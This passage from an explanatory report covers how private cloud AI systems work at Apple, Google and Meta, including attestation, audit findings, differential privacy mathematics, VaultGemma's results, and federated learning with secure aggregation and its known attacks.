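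2. As the sealed area starts up, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software in it, called a measurement. Changing a single character of the software gives a different fingerprint.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. This signed statement, called an attestation, also vouches for an encryption key that only the sealed software can use.
4. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software. The company can add entries to the log but can't quietly change or remove them. If the fingerprint is missing, the phone sends nothing.
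5. The phone encrypts the question and the retrieved messages so that only the attested software can open them.
6. The model writes its answer, the server encrypts it for the phone, and the software discards the request.

The companies also try to hide who sent each request. The phone sends its encrypted request through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's network address but can't read the request, and the server that reads the request doesn't see the address. The phone uses anonymous tokens to prove that it may use the service. The company signs these tokens without seeing their content, so it can't trace them to a person later. These measures make it hard for an attacker who controls one server to steer a chosen person's requests to it.

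### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that its most capable model would run on Google's servers, with Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers will stay in use as well. Apple still approves all the software, and its devices send data only to servers running that software. Apple phased in the full protections during a preview over the summer.

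*Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes Google's Private AI Compute, which supports Pixel phone features such as voice recording summaries and Magic Cue, which suggests information when people need it. The system combines AMD processors with AI chips designed by Google. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. According to PPC Land, Private Processing has also run Incognito Chat, a version of Meta's assistant that doesn't save conversations, since May 2026.

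| | Apple's own servers | Apple on Google's servers | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Apple | Intel, Nvidia, Google | AMD, Google | AMD, Nvidia |
| Who checks the server's software | The user's device | The user's device | Google's internal systems | The user's device |
| What the company publishes | The programs, a log of them and some source code | The same kind of programs and log, plus open-source host software | Fingerprints of the programs | Fingerprints in a log that Cloudflare runs |
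| How outsiders can test it | Run the server software themselves | Use live servers in research mode (promised in June 2026) | Read a commissioned audit; more access planned | Read commissioned audits |

The second row matters most for what a user has to take on trust. A Pixel phone relies on a key, and Google's internal systems check a server's software before letting the server use that key. Anderson and colleagues, who spent 100 person-days on the audit, concluded that this protects people well against a rogue employee, but that data could still get out if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". This is a weaker assurance than Google's own statement that the data is available only to the user.

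The auditors considered this unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that runs the model could build in a way to copy the data. By the same reasoning, people who use Apple's own servers have to trust Apple's chips. Apple does not make the hardware in Google's servers. For parts that could leak data if someone tampered with them, Apple requires proof rooted in at least two independent vendors, and it keeps a permanent record of every machine. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple wrote the host software as open source for others to inspect. These measures would make it harder for a single dishonest vendor to fake a secure server, but mistakes by more companies could matter.

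### What an attestation leaves unproved

An attestation shows which program is running, but not what the program does with the data. To show this, Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, wrote two programs that process photographs, one of which also kept something that a model could learn from. Both were on the approved list in their simulated log. Over 27 photographs, both passed every check and returned identical images.

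What the second program kept was a gradient, the adjustment that training on the photograph would make to a model. For one unit in a simple first layer, with input x, the gradient has two parts:

gradient for the weights = δ · x, and gradient for the bias = δ

Dividing the first by the second recovers x. Husain and Nguyen used about 48 KB of data per photograph to recover, almost exactly, the 64-by-64-pixel version their program had fed to the model. A server could therefore delete every photograph, as promised, and still hold enough data to rebuild a small copy of each.

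Dittmar and colleagues don't claim that Apple does this, and they didn't test its servers. Their example also needs the company to approve the dishonest program and list it publicly, where a researcher could find it. The chance of a researcher finding it depends on how readable the published programs are. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple doesn't release all its source code, that nobody can rebuild the programs from source to compare them, and that Apple has removed the labels that make machine code easier to follow. It is easier for an outsider to confirm that a server runs the published program than to work out everything the program does.

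They also sent more than 40,000 requests to Apple's servers and found that the answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with the servers not keeping requests, but the test couldn't detect a copy stored elsewhere.

### Flaws and how the companies responded

Most of the published flaws are in the software around the sealed area. Before Meta launched Private Processing, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for flaws. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious.

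One flaw was that the server loaded a settings file after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A dishonest employee could have used the file to add code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Another was that nothing tied an attestation to a particular connection, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have presented its old attestation from a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed both. In all, it resolved 16 issues fully and four partly, and gave reasons for not fixing eight minor ones.

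Dittmar and colleagues found smaller faults in Apple's system. A "one-time" token worked for two to five requests, and the servers skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code. The tokens also carried data that could link requests from the same device, though only the server handling a request received all of it. None of this exposed anyone's messages. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or checks. A researcher at another firm received $150,000 for a separate flaw in Private Cloud Compute, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026).

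Attacks on the chips are harder to fix. Trail of Bits notes that researchers have published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's sealed areas. These require access to the machine, which a data centre's operator has. AMD also does not claim its technology protects against some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from patterns such as how a program uses memory.

Meta restricts which processors it trusts, but acknowledges that the Nvidia chips in its system don't encrypt their memory or the links between them. It argues that the chips' packaging and the speed of the connections make interception difficult. Apple doesn't rely on hardware protection alone. It also requires all the software on the machine to be open to inspection and inaccessible to administrators.

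Timing can also reveal who sent a request. If only one person is using Google's service at a given moment, someone watching the service could match that person to the request. Google called this risk theoretical because in practice many users' requests arrive together.

### Fixing a product without seeing it fail

When an ordinary online service crashes, it often saves a copy of its memory so that engineers can see what went wrong. Google has turned this off in Private AI Compute because the copies could contain users' messages. It also removes everything from the logs except fixed text written by its programmers. A line that would have read "could not understand arrival time: Thurs 18.40" becomes "could not understand arrival time". Engineers can see that the software failed to interpret a time, but not how the user wrote it.

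Apple may record the approximate size of a request and its answer, which feature the person used, and how long the request took. If Siri gives last year's landing time, the record looks the same as it would for a correct answer. Apple also doesn't see if the user replies, "No, this Thursday," so it lacks the kind of correction that Jin and colleagues used for training.

Google and Apple can still collect statistics. Google's system can combine data from many users inside sealed servers and release only anonymous totals. Apple can study overall trends among people who have agreed to share analytics. Statistics work well for questions that someone has thought to ask, such as how often people use a feature, but badly for unexpected failures, which engineers usually discover by reading examples. Sealed servers can also run training, although engineers still can't read the data. *Toward provably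 private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google does this for its Android keyboard.

The assistant can still personalise its answers. Unlike the generic recommendations in Alibaba's experiment, they draw on each person's own data, so the assistant can be useful on the first day to anyone with a full inbox. But its mistakes take longer to fix. If it confuses two relatives with the same name, the fault may last until it happens to an employee, a paid tester, or a user who takes the trouble to report it.

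## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Differential privacy limits what results can reveal about any one person. It adds random noise, so that a count or a trained model would probably have come out much the same without that person's data. A sealed server stops a company from reading its users' messages, but the results that leave the server can still reveal private information. If a published count rises from 412 to 413 when one person joins, the change reveals that person's answer. A model trained inside a sealed server can output a phone number from its training data as easily as any other model. The noise that differential privacy adds also makes results less accurate, by an amount that depends mainly on how many people take part and who adds the noise.

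### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data, and a computation M that involves some randomness. In the form that McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If ε and δ were both 0, the results would have the same probabilities with or without the person's data, and nobody could learn anything from the results. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with the person's data as without it.

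Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's data and thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's is included. The table shows how confident the attacker could become after seeing the result, ignoring δ.

| ε | Odds can change by a factor of up to | An even chance can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% |

These are ceilings for the best-informed attacker imaginable, and most real attackers would learn less.

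The other number, δ (delta), is roughly a limit on the probability that someone loses more privacy than ε permits (Bun and Steinke, *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, 2016). It has to be tiny because a program that published each person's full record with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With 100 million people and a δ of one in a million, such a program could expose about 100 of them completely.

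The guarantee holds no matter what anyone later does with the result. A company can release a model trained with differential privacy and let people prompt it indefinitely without using up more of the privacy budget. But the guarantee covers only the results, so it doesn't stop the company from collecting, keeping or reading the data.

### How guarantees add up

Each further computation on the same data uses more of the privacy budget. By the simplest rule, k computations with a budget of ε each have a total budget of kε. For a training run of 100,000 steps, that total is too large to be a useful guarantee. It also overstates the privacy loss, because it is calculated as if the noise favoured the attacker at every step.

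Bun and Steinke's zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) gives a tighter total. It describes a computation by one number, ρ (rho), and requires that for every α greater than 1

D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα

where D_α, the Rényi divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger α gives more weight to the rare results that would reveal the most. This definition leads to simple arithmetic:

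- If one person can change a number by at most Δ, adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).
- The ρ values of successive computations add up.
- For any δ, a total of ρ guarantees ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Suppose a company publishes 100 counts about the same users, each with noise of standard deviation 10. One person changes each count by at most 1, so each count has ρ = 0.005, which at δ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to ε ≈ 0.53. Adding the ε values directly gives 53, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy, while adding the ρ values gives 0.5, or ε ≈ 5.8. With ρ, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of computations, which makes long training runs possible. Google states the guarantees for its phone keyboard's models in ρ.

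### Noise from every user, or noise added once

Under local differential privacy, each user's device adds noise to the data before sending it. Under central differential privacy, the organiser collects the true data and adds noise to the result, so users have to trust the organiser with their data, as OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains. For the same privacy guarantee, local differential privacy gives much less accurate results.

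The oldest local method is randomised response. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide to private machine learning, traces it to a 1965 paper by Warner. If a company wants to count the users who have typed a certain phrase, each phone can send the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. Any single "yes" could therefore be false, but it is three times as likely from someone who has typed the phrase as from someone who hasn't, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

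If 2% of users have typed the phrase, the expected share of "yes" reports is

y = ¾ × 0.02 + ¼ × 0.98 = 0.26

Among 10,000 users that makes 2,600 reports of "yes", of which only 150 come from people who used the phrase. The company knows how often phones lie, so it can work backwards:

estimate = 2y − 0.5, with standard error 2 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / n) ≈ 0.88 / √n

With 10,000 users, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so the company could easily get an estimate of 0.5% or 3.5%. With a million users, it is about 0.09 points, so the estimate will usually fall between 1.8% and 2.2%.

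A trusted centre with the true answers could count the 200 people and add noise once. At the same ε, Laplace noise, a standard choice, has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.3 people, however many users there are.

| Users | Standard error with local noise | Standard deviation of central noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 0.13 points |
| 10,000 | 0.88 points | 0.013 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.088 points | 0.00013 points |

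With either local or central noise, the same guarantee reduces accuracy more for a company with few users. With local noise, a start-up with 10,000 users could match the error of a rival with a million only if phones sent the true answer more than 99% of the time, which means an ε of about 4.9 instead of 1.1. The start-up therefore has to offer weaker privacy or accept less accurate results. With central noise, its disadvantage is proportionally greater but rarely matters, because an error of 1.3 people in 10,000 is already negligible. A sealed server that adds the noise itself can provide this accuracy without the company seeing the true answers.

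Central noise matters more when the groups are small, as in official statistics for a single town. On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned "noise infusion" from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish, though the order doesn't apply to companies. According to Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the order tells the agencies to prefer broader categories and to withhold figures only as a last resort. Dwork (2026), one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued in *An American privacy emergency* that the order would lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection or both.

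### How Apple polls phones about Genmoji

Genmoji is Apple's feature for making a custom emoji from a written request, such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". To find out which requests are popular, Apple collects data with noise added on each user's device.

Apple asks randomly chosen devices whose owners share analytics whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. A device may give the true answer, name a different fragment at random, or report no match. The reply doesn't include a network address or account identifier. Apple sets the rate of random answers so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people have used it, which keeps a request made by only one person hidden.

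The worked example suggests why the number is in the hundreds. With 10,000 users, the noise alone has a standard error of about 87 people, so a phrase needs roughly 260 users to stand out by three standard errors. With a million users, it needs about 2,600, a much smaller share of the total. Apple's description gives no ε for Genmoji, so nobody can repeat this calculation for the real system.

Polling works for short requests that many people phrase alike. Hardly any whole emails are identical, so polling doesn't work for them, and Apple uses artificial messages instead.

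### How private training works

Training a model involves far more than a few counts, since every step adjusts all of its parameters. The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes ordinary training as follows:

1. The software picks a random batch of examples. An outsider can't know which examples it picked, and this uncertainty lowers the privacy cost of the step.
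2. For each example separately, it calculates the gradient, the adjustment that the example calls for. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the software shortens it to C without changing its direction. This is called clipping, and it caps how far any one example can move the model.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise, in proportion to C, to the total for every parameter.
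4. It divides by the batch size to get an average and updates the model.
5. A program called a privacy accountant works out how much of the budget the steps have used together. Developers usually fix the number of steps in advance and choose the noise to fit.

In symbols, with B examples in a batch, the model learns from

[clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + noise] / B, where clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

Batch size matters so much because dividing by B shrinks the noise. VaultGemma, a private model with a billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, used batches of about 518,000 examples and noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 × C. After averaging, the noise in each parameter was about 0.0000012 × C. Over a billion parameters, the noise had a total length of about 0.04 × C, while the true average gradient was no longer than C. With a batch of 1,000, the same noise would have had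 a length of about 19 × C, far longer than the gradient.

The calculation also shows why larger models lose more accuracy. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, but the limit on the gradient's length stays the same.

### Protecting one message or one person

The definition compares datasets that differ in one person's data, but many developers apply it to datasets that differ in one example, such as a single message. This can give much weaker protection to a person who contributed many examples. Bun and Steinke proved that if the guarantee for one example is ρ, the guarantee for k examples together is k²ρ, where a larger value means weaker privacy.

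A company that sets its privacy budget per email could truthfully advertise ε ≈ 2 while guaranteeing almost nothing to anyone who uses email regularly. Suppose it trains with ρ = 0.04 per email, or ε ≈ 2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For someone with 10 emails in the training set, ρ rises to 4 and ε to about 23. With 100 emails, ε is about 590.

To protect a whole person, the developer combines everything that person contributed into one gradient before clipping it. This gives someone with a thousand emails the same maximum influence on the model as someone with one. The model loses much of what it could learn from heavy users, and the developer must know which data belongs to whom. Grouping also protects only the person who contributed the data, not other people mentioned in it. The model could still memorise a plumber's phone number that appears in 500 customers' inboxes, because removing any one customer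 leaves 499 copies.

Developers can also protect only part of each training example. *How to DP-fy ML* describes a variant for advertising that hides whether someone clicked but treats the advertisement as public. This requires much less noise than protecting the whole example. The same approach could hide whether a programmer accepted a suggestion from Cursor, but not the surrounding code, which is usually more sensitive.

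### Why private models need so many people

McKenna and colleagues measured how the accuracy lost to privacy changes with scale. They trained versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, and tested 18 levels of noise. They used the results to predict how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model, larger batches and more training steps.

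Private training works best with much smaller models. For a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For privacy budgets between 1 and 10, a good private run typically processes 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, whereas the usual advice for ordinary training is 20.

More computation also stops helping at some point, which ordinary scaling laws don't predict. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the gains stop at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. To improve the model further, the developer has to get data from more people or loosen the guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that even with a loose guarantee (ε of about 10), training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, and only a handful of companies have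 that many users.

The estimate assumes that each person contributes one sequence of text and that the model is trained from scratch. A company needs far fewer user messages if it starts with a model trained on public text and adjusts it on private data (fine-tuning), because the model has already learned English.

### VaultGemma and its results

Google applied these laws to VaultGemma, a differentially private model in its open Gemma family. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier Gemma model, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips and processed about 53 trillion tokens, so the model used each sequence roughly four times.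 The final error was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence that the scaling laws hold for models larger than the small ones used to derive them.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which is about the same size but has no privacy guarantee, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

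| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In a Google blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 was trained without noise, but it also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between it and VaultGemma.

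Practical work has moved to fine-tuning. Sinha (2026) presented Google's software to engineers in a June 2026 talk on the subject, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, and VaultGemma was still Google's main example. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), on the same software, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the method to a model that completes programmers' code. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the original training data, so it suits a company whose base model was trained only on text the company was free to expose.

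### False facts and repeated text

VaultGemma does worst relative to Gemma 3 on general knowledge. Noise hides whatever appears only once or twice in the training data, and many facts are that rare. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models often state something false when they haven't learned a fact. The researchers had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported.

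On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a model twice as large trained on the same kinds of data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the test articles postdated its release. On articles about AI products, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, well above GPT-2's 27.7% but still below both Gemma models.

Differential privacy reduced accuracy less in fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-J-6B on 355 Wikipedia articles about science and AI that the model had never seen, mixed with 20,000 others picked at random. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning with ε = 16 raised it to only 33.8%, about a fifth of the gain. On science topics, private fine-tuning kept somewhat more than a third of the gain. The differences are small and the margins of error are wide. Private fine-tuning did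 not noticeably reduce what the model already knew. A company with millions of users could use much larger batches, and so lose less accuracy to noise.

Their last experiment trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With enough noise to give an ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times per pass. The test had only 30 facts, so the exact threshold is weak evidence about a large product. But noise that makes rare facts harder to learn is a problem for an email summariser, which needs to handle unusual names and arrangements without inventing more familiar ones.

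The guarantee is weaker for text that appears many times, because it covers one sequence and not all its copies. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and found that it never reproduced the next 50. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, tested passages that occur at least five times in a public training set and have only one continuation. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of these exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. In one case, VaultGemma finished a long string of random-looking characters that it could not have guessed.

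The two tests are consistent, and neither shows a breach of the guarantee. VaultGemma's guarantee counts repeated copies as separate, and Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times. A developer can reduce the problem by removing duplicates before training. For private mail, the developer would also have to recognise the same phone number in different messages, which is harder than finding identical documents.

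### When is a budget too large?

Critics of differential privacy often point to the privacy budgets (ε) that companies choose. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, calls ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, and says that above 10 the guarantee alone is "vacuous". It adds that such low values are not yet practical for large models that generate text or images. VaultGemma reached an ε of 2, but its guarantee covers only individual sequences, and the model lost a lot of quality.

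Apple's early use of the method drew the same criticism. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that the company's software had a budget of 1 or 2 for each item, but allowed up to 16 a day across four features. That adds up to 480 in a month. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives a budget of 4 for keyboard suggestions, with at most two contributions a day, and says that contributions carry no identifier. Without identifiers, it is hard to link one person's reports and add up what they reveal. However, this protection depends on Apple handling the data as it says, and local noise is meant to remove the need for that trust.

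Defenders reply that a large budget can still protect secrets that are hard to guess. An attacker has a one in ten billion chance of guessing ten random digits. Access to a model trained with ε = 10 can raise that chance by a factor of at most 22,000, to about one in 450,000 (again ignoring δ). McKenna and colleagues say that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against someone testing whether a person's data was used. But they cite experiments in which training with even larger values prevented attackers from reconstructing the data.

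This reply is persuasive for phone numbers and passwords, but not for a secret with only two possible answers, such as whether someone has an illness, because an attacker starts with a good chance of being right. A company that uses a large privacy budget therefore needs other evidence, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends attacking the system to see what leaks and removing sensitive details beforehand. NIST, the US standards agency, published guidelines in 2025 to help buyers judge differential privacy claims, because the field lacks common standards. To judge a claim, a buyer needs to know ε, δ, whom or what the guarantee covers, and how often the budget renews.

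### Rare users and facts about groups

Noise reduces accuracy most for small groups. If 50 of 10,000 users write in a rare language, a poll with the local noise from the worked example can't detect them, because the standard error is 87 people. In training, clipping makes this worse. It shortens long gradients, which people whose writing is unusual tend to produce because the model predicts their text badly. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov that Ramesh and colleagues cite, made this case.

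This is partly unavoidable, because a method that hides each individual has to hide a group of one. But a group of 50 would still be visible under central noise of 1.3 people, and it disappears because of the choice to use local noise. A company can also pay members of small groups for data that they agree to share openly. It first has to know that the groups exist and that its product serves them badly, which is difficult to learn from noisy totals alone.

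Differential privacy also permits a company to learn facts about groups and use them against individuals. Near, Darais and colleagues explain in *NIST SP800-226 Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that a private analysis is supposed to reveal useful information about the population. If it finds that people who write certain phrases are likely to be looking for a new job, an employer could search for those phrases in the mail of someone who never took part. The employer would then learn that the person is probably looking for a new job. The guarantee still holds, because the company would have found the same pattern without any one participant. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people lose most of their privacy through data from others like them.

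Companies can learn about a group's members from a pattern that holds for the group, and no stricter kind of noise would stop them from using that information without making the analysis useless. Only limits on what companies may do with their conclusions can prevent this, such as Google's rule against targeting personalised advertisements by health or religion.

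## How does federated learning train a model on data held by many devices?

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal, but a company that uses it can still collect everyone's messages. Federated learning addresses that collection by training one shared model on data from many devices without giving the organiser readable access to any device's data. Google introduced the method in 2016 and uses it for Gboard, its phone keyboard, which suggests words and corrects mistakes. Daly and colleagues note that Apple has used it for its own keyboard and for Siri's speech recognition.

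Federated learning suits next-word prediction because the word someone types next is the word the model should have predicted. Emails don't come with summaries to learn from, so a phone full of them is much less useful for training a summariser this way.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, describe the original method, federated averaging. Training proceeds in rounds:

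1. The server picks some of the phones that are charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data, usually for several steps.
3. Each phone sends back an update, which lists how much each parameter changed. The data stays on the phone.
4. The server averages the updates in proportion to the number of examples behind each one, and applies the result to the model.

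Suppose three phones return updates of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5 for one parameter, after training on 10, 30 and 60 examples. The average is

(10 × 0.2 + 30 × (−0.1) + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = (2 − 3 + 30) / 100 = +0.29

A plain average would be +0.20. Weighting by the number of examples pulls the result towards the person who types most. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out this risk of bias.

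Averaging models only works if they start with the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small models to recognise handwritten digits, each model on its own 600 images. The average of the two models performed badly when they began with different random parameters, but when they began with the same ones, it had a lower error across the full training set than either model alone. Letting each phone take several training steps before sending an update also reduced the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. This saves time because sending updates takes longer than computing them.

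*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of Gboard's first next-word model. The model had 1.4 million parameters and trained for 3,000 rounds over five days, on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its top suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the simpler model it replaced. In live tests, it also beat a similar network that Google had trained on its servers with other text. This is some evidence that people's real typing is more useful for training than substitute text, although the training methods also differed.

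### What an update reveals

An update can reveal what someone typed. Language models have a row of parameters for each word in their vocabulary, and in many designs, training changes a word's row only if the word appeared in the input. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) explain in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that anyone who sees which rows changed can tell which words were in the phone's training text. The changed rows don't show the order of the words, but newer attacks can reconstruct that too. According to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), the best attacks recover the text behind a single update almost perfectly.

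Averaging the updates makes it harder to recover training data from them but doesn't always prevent it. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a participant who never sees anyone else's update. The attacker receives the model before and after a round, works out the average update from the difference, and subtracts their own contribution. The attacker then lists the words whose rows changed, has the model propose sentences made of those words, and calculates the update each sentence would have caused. When a sentence fits, the attacker subtracts its effect, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find.

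In one test, four other participants each trained a 160-million-parameter model on 32 sentences from film reviews. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and produced no false ones. The attacker found only 51 in the first pass, and the rest by progressively subtracting what they had already found.

The share of sentences the attack recovers falls towards zero as the average covers more text. Gboard averages updates from thousands of phones, so the attack is a more realistic threat to a handful of hospitals training a model together. In the test, clipping the updates made no difference, but adding noise stopped the attack completely, even at the lowest level tested.

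### Masks that cancel in the sum

The server needs only the total of the devices' updates to train the model. Secure aggregation, a protocol that Bonawitz and Ivanov's team designed, lets the server compute that total from masked updates without seeing the individual ones.

In the example, the server needs the sum of 2, −3 and 30. Each pair of phones secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. Suppose phones A and B agree on 7, A and C on 12, and B and C on 5:

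| Phone | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 7 + 12 | 21 |
| B | −3 | − 7 + 5 | −5 |
| C | 30 | − 12 − 5 | 13 |
| Sum | 29 | 0 | 29 |

Each phone masks its number of examples the same way, so the server gets the total, 100, and uses it to compute the average, 0.29. In the real protocol, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range and reveals nothing by itself.

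Phones often lose their connection partway through, and then their partners' masks no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each phone splits the secret behind its masks into pieces and gives one to every other phone. If a phone drops out, the others send the server enough pieces to rebuild that phone's masks and remove them from the total.

A dishonest server could exploit this by declaring a phone lost when its message was only late, rebuilding the masks, and reading the update. Each phone therefore also adds a private mask that it shares with no partner. The other phones will help the server remove either the private mask or the shared ones, but never both for the same phone. The protocol works even if a third of the phones drop out. With about 1,000 phones and a million numbers per update, it sends 1.73 times as much data as unprotected updates would.

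The server also passes the encryption keys between the phones, so it could still impersonate phones if it broke the protocol at that stage. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits the guarantee to a server that follows the protocol but may inspect what it receives.

Google used secure aggregation for only two of the more than twenty Gboard language models described in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and found it notably slower. For the others, Google combined the updates as they arrived, kept no record of individual ones and restricted which staff had access. These are sensible precautions, but users had to trust Google to follow them.

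### Where the noise enters

Secure aggregation doesn't stop the finished model from memorising text, so Google adds differential privacy. Each phone clips its update to a maximum length before sending it, and the server adds noise to the total. Gboard's private training also weights all updates equally instead of by number of examples, so a heavy typist has no more influence than anyone else.

With C = 0.3, the third phone's +0.5 shrinks to +0.3, and the plain average becomes about +0.13. Gboard adds noise to the total with a standard deviation of 7 × C, or 2.1 here. Divided among three phones, that leaves noise of 0.7 in the average, much larger than the average itself. Gboard uses at least 6,500 phones per round, which reduces the noise to about 0.0003.

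Phones can also share the work of adding noise. If 10,000 phones each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total noise has a standard deviation of only 100, because the noise partly cancels. Combined with secure aggregation, this method gives some protection from the server itself. Each phone adds far less noise than it would under local differential privacy, where the noise has to hide each update on its own.

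DP-SGD relies partly on picking examples at random. Google can't do this with phones, because they take part when their owners plug them in. Gboard instead uses an algorithm called DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of updates. The noise in this total grows slowly over thousands of rounds while the signal builds up. The privacy guarantee depends on how often each phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between, so Google made phones wait at least one to six days before contributing again.

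The table shows four of Xu and colleagues' next-word models. The privacy budget is ρ, the measure used in zCDP, and covers everything one device contributes. The last column compares how often people picked each model's suggestions with how often they picked the previous model's.

| Language | Estimated devices | ρ | Previous model | Change in suggestions picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 1.86 | Simple word statistics | +4.0% |
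| German | 3.2 million | 0.48 | Simple word statistics | +8.3% |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | 0.25 | Neural network without noise | −0.3% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 0.45 | Neural network without noise | +0.2% |

Users barely noticed when a private model replaced a non-private network of the same kind. These models are tiny and have millions of contributors, and McKenna and colleagues' scaling laws predict that noise does the least harm under those conditions. Google also trained the models on public web text first, which saved about 1,000 training rounds. The privacy guarantee is much weaker in Portugal than in Brazil because Portugal has too few users to spread participation out as widely.

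### Who the old system left out

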